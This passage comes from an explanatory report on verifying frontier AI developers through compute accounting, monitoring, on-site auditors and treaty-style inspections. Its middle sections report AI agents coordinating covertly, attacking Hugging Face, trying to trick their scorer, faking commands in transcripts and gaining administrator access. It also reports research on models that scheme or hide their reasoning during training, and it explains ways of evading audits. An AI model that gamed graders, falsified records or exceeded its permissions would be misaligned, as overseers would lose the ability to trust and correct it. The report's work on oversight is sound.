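If the prover cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the check outright. If the repeated computation gives a different output, the prover may have lied about the job or something may have broken, so the verifier investigates. If the three computers disagree, that also leads to an investigation, and no result leaves the cluster.

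For this to work, the repeated computation has to match the original exactly, because any output that nobody can reproduce might contain a hidden message. Exact matches are difficult because AI chips round as they calculate. With three significant figures, adding 0.4 to 100 and then adding 0.4 again gives 100, but adding 0.4 to 0.4 first and then adding 100 gives 101. When thousands of chip cores add the same numbers in a different order, they get slightly different answers. Cankaya argues that the prover can solve this by recording the type of chip, the exact weights, how the work was divided, the software versions and the number of requests that the chips processed together. Only the number of requests changes during normal operation. Cankaya has reproduced results exactly this way for a model with about 4 billion weights, which is far smaller than frontier models.

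#### What the design leaves open

The system covers only data centres that the verifier knows about. Even in those, a hidden job could send out its results by a route other than the monitored link, such as radio signals or fluctuations on a power line. Cankaya thinks it is much more realistic to hold such leaks below about a thousand bits a second than to stop them entirely. At that rate, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but a page of text would take less than half a minute. The limit would therefore protect much better against the theft of a large model than against somebody secretly reading a model's answers.

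Cankaya presents the paper as a draft and asks specialists to find its mistakes. Nobody has built the whole system. It needs a device, hard-wired to resist hacking, that removes hidden signals from network traffic, and the best existing version is a reprogrammed commercial switch. It is also unclear how to install and power the taps securely, and how much of a data centre's ordinary outgoing traffic the prover could explain. A mismatch or a wiped chip could be either an accident or a sign of cheating. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on a procedure for such disputes but does not say what it should be.

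Auditors of a single company could also capture everything and check only a sample, and their task would be easier. They are less likely than a rival state to steal the company's secrets, and a sceptical insurer would probably accept one trusted cluster in place of three computers run by parties that distrust one another. The taps would still have to be outside the company's control.

### How many checks are enough?

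Random checks can be surprisingly economical, and Shavit brought the idea to AI chips by proposing that inspectors pick chips at random from a directory of their owners. Suppose the developer has declared N chips and misused d of them, and the auditors check n at random. Each misused chip has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping the sample, so the chance that all of them escape is approximately

(1 − n/N)^d.

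Setting this equal to β, the chance of a miss that the auditors are willing to accept, gives

n = N(1 − β^(1/d)).

For our developer's 100,000 chips and a 5 per cent chance of a miss, the formula gives these results:

| Misused chips | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 299 |
| 100 | about 2,950 |
| 10 | about 25,900 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

When many chips are misused, the number of checks auditors need depends almost entirely on the share misused and hardly at all on the size of the fleet. If 10,000 of a company's million chips were misused, auditors would need only about 300 checks. They can therefore detect large violations with few checks in even the biggest fleets, but the number needed rises steeply as violations shrink.

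Cankaya applies the same arithmetic to zero-knowledge proofs, and estimates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a model with 13 billion weights. If all the proofs passed, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 answers in 10,000 were false. A model 100 times larger would need about 1,000 chips for the same assurance, assuming that the computation needed for each proof keeps rising as slowly with model size as early measurements suggest.

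#### Chips or chip-hours

A hidden run of 10²⁵ operations needs about 7 million chip-hours. Our developer could spread it over about 3,200 chips for the whole quarter, or use all 100,000 chips for just under three days. Inspectors who visited once and checked a few hundred chips would very probably catch the slow version, but they would miss the fast one unless they came on the right days. Sampling from records of the whole quarter would be better. Either version takes up about 3.2 per cent of the available chip-hours, so a random sample of 92 chip-hours would have a 95 per cent chance of including part of the run. This works only if there is a trustworthy record of every hour, which is one reason proposers want taps, sensors or saved copies of the weights.

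#### When a check can fail

The formula assumes that a check always recognises misuse, a condition Cankaya also attaches to an equivalent calculation. This is a strong assumption, because a developer that expected to be inspected would disguise its hidden run, perhaps as one of the research experiments in its account.

Suppose a developer has misused 10 of its 100,000 chips, and a check on a misused chip detects the misuse only one time in ten. Auditors who checked every chip would still have about a 35 per cent chance of missing all the misuse, since 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the checks fail independently. If the developer has found a disguise that fools the test every time, checking more chips will not help. Staging hidden runs to test the auditors may therefore be a better use of money than checking a larger sample.

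### Chips that are missing from the list

Random sampling cannot find a chip that the developer has not declared, just as rechecking a list of training runs cannot find one that was left off it. If our developer has another 5,000 chips in a building it has told nobody about, checking all 100,000 on the list would not reveal them. In the formula, N counts only the declared chips, so the 95 per cent applies only to them.

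Auditors need to check the developer's list of chips against another source, such as the sales records of chip makers and cloud companies or the developer's own financial accounts. At $30,000 each, 5,000 undeclared chips would cost $150 million. That would stand out in the accounts of a small company but could go unnoticed at one that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres, especially if an affiliate or a friendly investor bought the chips.

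*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well anyone could find hidden chips worldwide. It uses figures from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without identifying the owners, and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch had located the data centres of only about 15 per cent of the chips, though it had looked only for large sites.

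Satellite images can help auditors find large data centres. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. One program that searches satellite images for data centres found all of the sites above 10 megawatts in its test and none of those below, although the test included only a handful of small sites. Smaller data centres are harder to spot. One with the computing power of 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with the power of 100 fits inside a shipping container.

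These limits apply to owners who are not trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if owners are trying to hide, nobody can rule out hidden sites with the computing power of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. At the speed assumed for our developer's chips, 10,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, and 100,000 could perform about 3 × 10²⁶. The proposed international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. In 90 days, a hidden site of either size could therefore break some of those agreements but not others.

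New chips are easier to track than old ones. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. A government could have these companies record every chip that leaves their factories, which would make it much harder for a developer to obtain chips secretly. These records would not cover the millions of chips already sold. A private auditor could not set up such a scheme and would have to rely on whatever records governments and manufacturers chose to share.

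A developer might also split a forbidden run, doing half in the unexplained hours of its declared chips and half at a hidden site, so that each half is too small to attract attention. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests guarding against this by setting a lower limit for each kind of check, such as half the overall limit.

### What chip records cannot show

Even a perfect account of every chip would miss acts that need very little computing, or no extra computing, such as switching off a safety filter. If eight chips could retrain a model in a day to stop refusing dangerous requests, that would take 192 chip-hours, less than a millionth of our developer's chip-hours for the quarter. Auditors sampling at random would need to check more than 3 million chip-hours to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

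Brundage and colleagues' example of an AAL-4 conclusion concerns limits on this sort of fine-tuning, and compute accounting cannot support it. Auditors would need evidence about every job, however small. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, only network taps and security features built into the chips might be able to provide that evidence.

Thresholds also become outdated as better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computing. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations to train when an agreement was signed might later need far fewer. Governments could lower the threshold, but hidden runs of the new size would be harder to distinguish from ordinary errors in the account.

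An account of the developer's computation would miss stolen weights almost entirely, because copying a file takes negligible computation and the thief would run the model on somebody else's chips. A network tap might detect a huge file being sent out, but not a drive carried out in somebody's pocket. Cankaya's system would use guards and cameras to monitor who enters and leaves a data centre, which would also be sensible in an ordinary audit.

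Chip records also don't capture decisions or motives. They could show that our developer trained a model in March, but not that its safety team had advised against it, that a manager had hidden a worrying test result, or that the company had split a run in two to stay below a threshold. To uncover such facts, Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing the company's public statements with its private documents and giving employees protected ways to report what the auditors have not seen, including bounties for whistleblowers.

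## What would continuous access involve?

Chip records don't show decisions, motives or small acts. Auditors can learn about those only by watching the company at work or talking to people who were there, and a single audit gives them little time for either. It also lets a dishonest company prepare before the auditors arrive and change things after they leave.

Suppose auditors spend three weeks each March at the developer in our example. Its managers know the dates, so in February they can pause a hidden training run, copy the half-trained model onto drives they lock away, and rehearse answers with the engineers. They can restart the run in April. Even excellent auditors might learn nothing about the other 49 weeks. An honest company's systems also change quickly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

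Continuous access is meant to remove both advantages. It includes automated monitoring, which runs all the time but covers only what it is connected to. It also gives people standing access, so they can investigate a hunch in any log or office, though they cannot look everywhere at once.

### What machines can watch

Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company about as often as it changes. Auditors would examine what changes slowly, such as security practices and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger its own review. Automated monitoring would cover what changes fastest, such as the behaviour of the model customers use and the settings around it.

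Our developer's auditors could keep a bank of dangerous requests, send a selection to the live model every day and record how often it refuses. If the certified model refused 98 per cent of them and the live one refuses 91 per cent, something has changed, even if the company hasn't announced it. The auditors could also compare hashes of the settings files, which would reveal even a one-line change. These checks guard against a company that passes its audit and then loosens its safeguards. They fail if the company learns to recognise the auditors' requests or controls the software that reports the results, and they cover only systems the auditors know about.

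#### Certificates that lapse

The automatic downgrade at AAL-3 is meant to give the alert consequences, so that the company cannot carry on advertising an old certificate. To make it work, Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to define what counts as a material change and list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers reach the model.

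Nobody has yet agreed what counts as a material change to an AI system, and a dishonest company could stay below any threshold for change between versions by moving in small steps. Suppose a review starts whenever the refusal rate falls by 2 percentage points from one version to the next. Ten successive falls of 1 point would take the rate from 98 per cent to 88 per cent without triggering a review. Auditors should therefore compare each version with the one they certified. A very sensitive threshold would cause too many false alarms. If the company makes 20 changes a day and 1 per cent of them set off a false alarm, the auditors face 73 unnecessary reviews a year and may start approving changes without checking them properly.

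#### Is the audited model the one customers use?

A company could also show auditors one model and sell another. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to check for this even at AAL-2, by developing a statistical signature of the model they audited. A language model chooses its words partly at random, and different models give the same word different probabilities. Suppose the audited model finishes a certain sentence with the word "river" 60 per cent of the time. In 1,000 attempts it will do so about 600 times, with a standard deviation of about 15. If the model on sale does so only 500 times, the gap is more than six standard deviations, too large to be plausibly due to chance.

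The method has two weaknesses. Light retraining might barely change the probabilities the auditors measure, and a company that can spot the auditors' queries could send those to the audited model and all other queries to a different one. Hardware attestation gives stronger evidence, though it has the limits described earlier.

#### One-way links

Hackers could exploit a permanent connection set up for auditors. A data diode could reduce this risk by letting data travel in only one direction. In a typical design, an optical fibre joins a light source on the sending side to a light sensor on the receiving side. The receiving side has no light source, so no data can travel back, whatever software either side is running. Nuclear power plants use data diodes to send operating readings to outside offices without exposing the control systems.

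Our developer could use a data diode to send its auditors hourly totals of chip use, hashes of its settings files and the results of the daily tests. Because the diode controls only the direction of the data, the company would also want to check what goes into the link and limit its speed. At 10 kilobits a second, the link could carry about 108 megabytes a day. That is plenty for such reports but, as with Cankaya's limit on hidden signals, far too little to smuggle out a large model.

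The one-way link also helps the auditors. They study their own copy of the records, so the company cannot see which entries interest them or revise entries it has already sent. This does not stop the company from sending false data from the start. The receiver also cannot request lost data again, so a gap might be a technical fault or a deliberate omission. Numbering the records would reveal the gap but not its cause, so someone would have to investigate.

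### Auditors who stay

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, has stationed resident inspectors at them since the late 1970s, usually at least two per site. The inspectors have an office at the plant, walk around the site, read the plant's logs and watch the operators. Federal rules entitle them to the same access as the plant's employees. The NRC limits how long an inspector can stay at one site.

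A company can stage its behavior for three weeks, but it is much harder to do so every day in front of a permanent auditor who knows what normal work there looks like. An auditor with a desk at the developer might notice that a team has stopped coming to planning meetings, or that nobody will say what a certain computing cluster is for.

Resident inspectors can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining was holding back the high-pressure coolant. The damage had built up for years while NRC inspectors worked at the site, and they had not followed up on signs such as rust and acid deposits that kept clogging filters. The operator had also persuaded the NRC to let it postpone an inspection of the lid. In 2006, the operator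 agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information.

Similarly, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises American national banks, keeps teams of examiners at the largest ones all year round. It had dozens of examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when a small group of traders in London lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left figures for the traders' unit out of its regular reports to the OCC, and that the examiners had failed to follow up on the missing information.

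At JPMorgan, the examiners worked on site but relied on what the bank sent them. An auditor who sat in our developer's office and read the developer's dashboards would have the same problem. Embedded auditors need measurements the company does not supply and a list of the reports they should be receiving, and they need to ask about any that don't arrive. They also need to move on before they become too friendly with the company's staff. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies in either direction, so that auditors are not hoping for a job at the company they audit.

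### Visits without warning

Unannounced inspections, which AAL-4 requires, counter preparation most directly. If inspectors choose *k* days a year at random, and a hidden run lasts *d* days, the chance that at least one visit falls during the run is

1 − (1 − d/365)^k.

With 12 visits a year, inspectors would have a 97 per cent chance of arriving during a 90-day run. But our developer could do a run of 10²⁵ operations in just under three days by using all its chips, and inspectors would have only about a 9 per cent chance of arriving during that run.

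Even if inspectors arrive in time, an engineer can stop a program in seconds while they wait at the gate. The NRC's rules forbid plant staff to tell others that an inspector has arrived. An AI company could accept the same rule, though instant messaging would make it hard to enforce. Inspections work better against things that cannot be hidden quickly, such as a hall full of undeclared servers. They also work better alongside machine monitoring, since the company would have to explain why a cluster's power use collapsed just as inspectors reached reception. Neither inspections nor monitoring helps with a building the auditors do not know about.

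#### Talking to staff

AAL-3 auditors can interview all relevant personnel. It matters that the auditors choose whom to interview, because managers would choose people with nothing damaging to say. Auditors might ask five engineers, separately and without a manager present, what was running on a cluster in the second week of May. If the engineers are inventing an answer, they will probably contradict each other on details they didn't rehearse. Interviews are therefore a better way to detect false records than checking the records.

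Interviews fail when staff are loyal to the company, are frightened or don't know the answer. A private auditor cannot compel anyone to answer, and an employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement may not know whether it permits an honest reply. The company would need to tell its staff in writing that they may answer honestly.

### Who chooses the auditors, and who pays them?

The measures so far assume that the auditors want to find what the company is hiding. AAL-4 requires several independent teams in case one of them does not want to find it.

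Two teams can also estimate how many problems both have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 problems, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the problems the first team found, so it probably finds about half of all problems, which would put the total at about 30. Together the teams have found 25 different problems, so about five probably remain. Ecologists use much the same method to count fish in a lake. The estimate will be too low if both teams search the same easy places, and a deliberately hidden problem is unlikely to be in one of them.

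Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that need auditing, so excluding them all could leave too few auditors. They would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs. They concede that a lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor with a conflict of interest who does the real work, and suggest that lead auditors personally sign their findings.

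An auditor who depends on the company for income has a reason not to look too hard, so the company needs to hide less. Even if the fee is the same whatever the auditors conclude, they may worry about losing the next contract. Under rules in other fields, a client threatens an audit firm's independence when it provides more than about 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors of frontier AI could stay below those limits, since there are so few companies to audit.

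At AAL-3, somebody other than the company has to pay the auditors. MINT reports that Brundage has suggested a pooled industry fund, or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". The NRC already works roughly this way. Industry fees cover most of its budget, but no plant chooses its inspector. Changing who pays still leaves auditors dependent on the company for access, and they may soften a report to be invited back.

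### Paying people to talk

When a company's leaders are doing the hiding, they control the official channels, and a tip from an employee may be the auditors' best chance. AAL-4 includes bounties for people who disclose undeclared computing or theft. If *m* people know about a hidden run and each has an independent chance *p* of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is

1 − (1 − p)^m.

If 20 people each have a 5 per cent chance of talking, the chance that at least one talks is 64 per cent. A bounty that raises each person's chance to 15 per cent brings this to 96 per cent. If only three people know, the chance with the same bounty is 39 per cent, which is a good reason to expect a careful cheat to have AI agents do most of the work.

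These figures are optimistic because, as the Volkswagen case shows, colleagues share loyalties and fears, so if one keeps quiet the others probably will too. A bounty also attracts false tips, and one that grows with the size of the offence gives employees a reason to delay reporting. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. A private auditor collects no penalties, so somebody would have to fund the bounties in advance and decide which tips had earned them.

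### How far away is current practice?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of what the industry was doing. Outsiders have since gained more access. That year METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, ran a pilot to assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning. This access addressed a weakness of product testing, but the assessment covered a single month.

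#### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

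Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI set the dates the review would cover and supplied the data. The team questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR could publish the general terms of the arrangement, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR stated in its report that, except where noted, the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free credit for running OpenAI's models.

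The review is a useful example of how outsiders can look for missing evidence. OpenAI at first provided about 285 agent transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. The team then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages.

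This check would catch a careless omission but might miss a deliberate one, because the messages and the transcripts both came from OpenAI, and a company that wanted to hide an agent could have removed it from both. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did so. METR describes OpenAI's staff as forthcoming, and OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, which companies that are hiding something don't usually do.

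The agents were a more serious threat to the evidence. In at least 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had faked commands, so the record differed from what they had run. The cases METR found were small and obvious. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator permissions on the computers that hosted it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had materially altered the messages but could not rule it out. A one-way link that copied every message out as an agent wrote it would have largely removed that doubt.

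The material was also too much for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the incident. METR acknowledges that Sol made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying and could have lied. An auditor built on the audited model scores 0 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for shared technology.

The review also had limits that more time on the premises would not have removed. MINT quotes the agreement as excluding "How this behavior arose during training and how it could be addressed." This exclusion mattered because OpenAI's own report, as MINT relays it, described increasing rates of complex cheating during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and acknowledged that training had reinforced the behaviour. METR wants independent researchers to examine such causes too.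 The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

METR openly acknowledges pressure on its independence, which it faced even though it had refused payment. It relies on good relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in. It says this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

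The review comes closest to AAL-1, whose auditors can already read a model's reasoning and interview key staff. Tracing messages goes further and resembles the direct checks that AAL-2 auditors make, but the review was short and covered one incident, and the company set the limits and supplied the evidence.

#### Apollo's proposal to look inside training

Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, wants outsiders to examine training, the stage that METR's agreement left out. Its *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a model might start to scheme, meaning that it covertly pursues goals of its own, and show signs of it halfway through training. Further training might then teach it to hide those signs, so tests of the finished model would find nothing. Apollo is very uncertain how likely this is, but there is some evidence that models change in relevant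 ways during training. MINT describes a later Apollo experiment on partly trained versions of OpenAI's o3. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier version sided with whatever would grade it, against the developer's wishes, 40 per cent of the time, and a later version did so 87 per cent of the time.

The proposal would expand access in stages. Outsiders would begin by testing versions of the model saved during training. The easiest way is for the developer to run the outsiders' tests and return the results, though Apollo would prefer to question the saved versions directly. Next, outsiders would inspect the training material, including the tasks the model practised on and the rewards it received. They would also review the developer's decisions during the training run.

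This last step addresses a subtle form of concealment that may be unintentional. Engineers who notice alarming reasoning might add training examples in which the reasoning looks nicer. Doing this once may be sensible, but Apollo is concerned that a developer who does it often enough may in effect train the model to hide its thinking, and would then have an incentive to play down how often it intervened.

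Developers will worry about their secrets, which Apollo Research divides into two kinds. Training data are valuable mainly in bulk, so a developer can keep the analysis on its own machines and restrict how much data leaves them. A training method may be short enough to state in a sentence, and an outsider who learns it will remember it despite any network restrictions. Apollo suggests confidentiality agreements for those secrets. It also suggests starting with an old training run, or with only the data used between two saved versions of a model. An assessment could proceed alongside training, so it need not delay a release. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in their adoption.

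The first step gives an auditor who presumes deception about AAL-1 assurance, because a developer that runs the tests can also substitute a better-behaved version of the model or edit the results. The full proposal is closest to AAL-3, at least for training, because AAL-3 auditors can also see training data and review major decisions as the company makes them. It still falls short of AAL-3 because the developer logs its own decisions and could omit one. Apollo designed the proposal mainly to catch a deceptive model rather than a deceptive developer.

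#### The Illinois law

METR and Apollo depend on invitations from developers, but Illinois will soon require large developers to let an auditor in. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. The law makes Illinois the first American state to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year. MINT gives the threshold as $500 million in annual revenue.

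Each of these developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines partly in terms of the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. According to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the plan must also cover risks from models the company uses internally, and the law sets rules on auditors' access and on publishing audit results. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the law also protects employees who raise safety concerns and creates confidential channels for them. These protections make it safer to speak up, but they are not a financial reward for doing so.

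The penalties are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) reports that only the state's attorney general can pursue them, up to a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue. The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028.

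An Illinois audit could come closest to AAL-2. It would examine how a company follows its own safety plan, which is broader than testing one product, and the auditor would have legal rights of access. An annual audit that the company commissions cannot reach AAL-3, because our developer could prepare for it, and an auditor who checked the company against its published plan might never learn of a training run that nobody had reported under that plan.

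#### The White House accord

Six companies have promised to move sooner but do less under a voluntary White House accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, each company should set up internal controls on its models and a team to check them. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls work, and a committee of independent directors should oversee everyone involved. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

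The companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that they would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026". They also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

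Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, identifies a larger gap, objecting that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, and one might hire the firm that helped design its controls. Desai runs the assessment firm Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is sound.

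For now, the accord comes nearest to AAL-1. The monitoring it mentions could develop into the continuous presence that AAL-3 requires, but none of the published commitments lets an auditor look wherever it likes, and the companies hire the auditors. The committee of independent directors helps protect against staff who deceive their own leadership, but it would be much less useful against a chief executive who decides what the directors see.

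## What does "treaty-grade" verification mean?

The Illinois law and the White House accord both leave a developer to hire its own auditor. An American insurer might accept that, but the Chinese government would have little reason to. Brundage and colleagues have governments like that in mind when they describe AAL-4 as offering "treaty-grade" confirmation of a company's risks. The phrase has no agreed definition, but they borrow the idea from arms control, where negotiators have a well-known test of whether verification is good enough.

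### Detecting a violation in time to respond

The test comes from Paul Nitze, an American negotiator of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress*, Nitze told the Senate that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit of the violation.

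The test tolerates small violations. According to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, a press report of the testimony, Nitze admitted that no inspection system could guarantee that the Soviets had not hidden some missiles. But a secret force big enough to matter would be costly and risky to keep, and without test flights the Soviets would trust it less every year. In 1992, Secretary of State James Baker said that verification should also reveal patterns of minor violations that posed no immediate danger.

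Whether a violation is significant depends on how much it can change. Ford (2009), in *FMCT Verification*, calls the Nitze-Baker standard the closest thing to an official test and notes that it gets harder to meet as weapons get scarcer. If China had 200 to 300 warheads, material for another 30 would not upset the balance, but a single bomb would in a world that had abolished nuclear weapons. An agreement that only slowed AI development could therefore work with much looser checks than one that banned some kind of model.

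AAL-4, like Nitze's test, aims for detection before significant harm occurs, but Nitze's test also requires a response. NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* likewise lists the response to a violation, along with detection and its timing, among the things that make an agreement viable. A state that caught the Soviets cheating could build its own missiles, whereas an auditor can do little more than withdraw a certificate and report the violation to someone with more power.

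Auditors would also have less time to detect a hidden AI model than a hidden missile force. Building a missile force takes years, but the developer in our example could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in under three days and use the model on the fourth. If the auditors balance the chip account every quarter, they might not discover the run for three months, which would be soon enough only if the model could do little harm in the meantime. A hidden model would also stay reliable, unlike a hidden missile, because the developer could test it indoors and copy it perfectly, though newer models would eventually outclass it.

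### The amount, the time and the odds

The IAEA has put numbers on a similar idea. It sets the amount of nuclear material that counts as significant, the time within which inspectors should notice that it is missing, and the probability that they will. It also distinguishes direct-use material, which can go into a bomb without further enrichment or transmutation in a reactor, from indirect-use material, which needs more processing first.

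| Material | Amount that matters | Time allowed for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

Each amount is roughly what a state would need for one bomb, including what it would lose in manufacture. The times reflect how long the state would take to turn the material into bomb parts. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* sets out the pessimistic assumptions behind these times: the state already has every facility it needs, has practised with substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. The agency may allow more time in a country where it has concluded there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

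Planners have traditionally treated a 90 per cent probability of detection as high, 50 per cent as medium and 20 per cent as low. Suppose a store holds 400 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, so a state would have to empty four to obtain 8 kg. By the sampling formula used earlier for chips, inspectors would need to measure 176 containers for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one empty, 64 for a 50 per cent chance and 22 for a 20 per cent chance.

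Governments have agreed no such numbers for AI, and Brundage and colleagues give none for AAL-4, whose auditors should "quickly" detect even "relatively small" hidden runs. Our developer's auditors could, for example, promise a 95 per cent chance of detecting, within a month, any undeclared run of 10²⁵ operations. Such a run would take up nearly 10 per cent of the company's chip-hours in a 30-day month, so a random sample of 30 chip-hours would be enough if the whole run fell within that month, the records were complete and the auditors recognised the run whenever they sampled it. Three monthly samples of 30 would take about as much work as the single quarterly sample of 92 calculated earlier, and the auditors would learn of a violation sooner.

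The amount would be harder to set for computing than for plutonium. Physics roughly fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a dangerous model.

### Guarding a factory gate

The INF Treaty is an example of this kind of checking. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, including 654 SS-20s. But the factory in the closed city of Votkinsk that had assembled the SS-20 went on assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters on similar railcars. As *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains, the Americans needed to be sure that no SS-20 was leaving the plant disguised as an SS-25.

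The treaty let the United States station up to 30 inspectors at the factory gate, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could patrol the perimeter but not go inside. The first 24 arrived on 2 July 1988. They measured any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile. The treaty also let them install an X-ray machine called CargoScan, which could measure the missile inside its canister. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, so the machine had to detect a difference of 20 centimetres.

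Eight times a year, the inspectors could also pick a missile and have its canister opened. If 100 missiles left in a year and 10 were disguised SS-20s, eight random openings would have had about a 58 per cent chance of exposing at least one. That was a useful deterrent, but the remaining 42 per cent chance of missing them all shows why the Americans also wanted to X-ray every railcar.

The Soviet Union gained the same rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, where a private company, the Hercules Corporation, had made rocket motors for American missiles. Hercules put a two-mile fence around 185 acres of its site, trained its staff in security, and let Soviet inspectors, accompanied by American escorts, check large loads among the 400 to 500 vehicles that left each week. A government can therefore commit a private company to admitting a rival's inspectors.

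#### When the Soviets refused the X-ray

CargoScan was ready in January 1990, but Soviet officials objected to how the Americans planned to operate it, including how they would store the tapes. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, but the Soviets would not let the Americans scan it, so it waited in a building under American observation. On 9 March the Soviets took it away and sent out two more railcars without scans. The inspectors had the first canister opened, examined the other two cars by hand and protested. Experts from both governments then spent five days at the plant and agreed on new procedures. Scanning began before the end of the month.

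The inspectors could cope with the refusal because they had other methods, and the two governments had a standing commission for such disputes. An audit of an AI company would also need alternative methods and a standing body to handle disputes.

#### What the gate could not show

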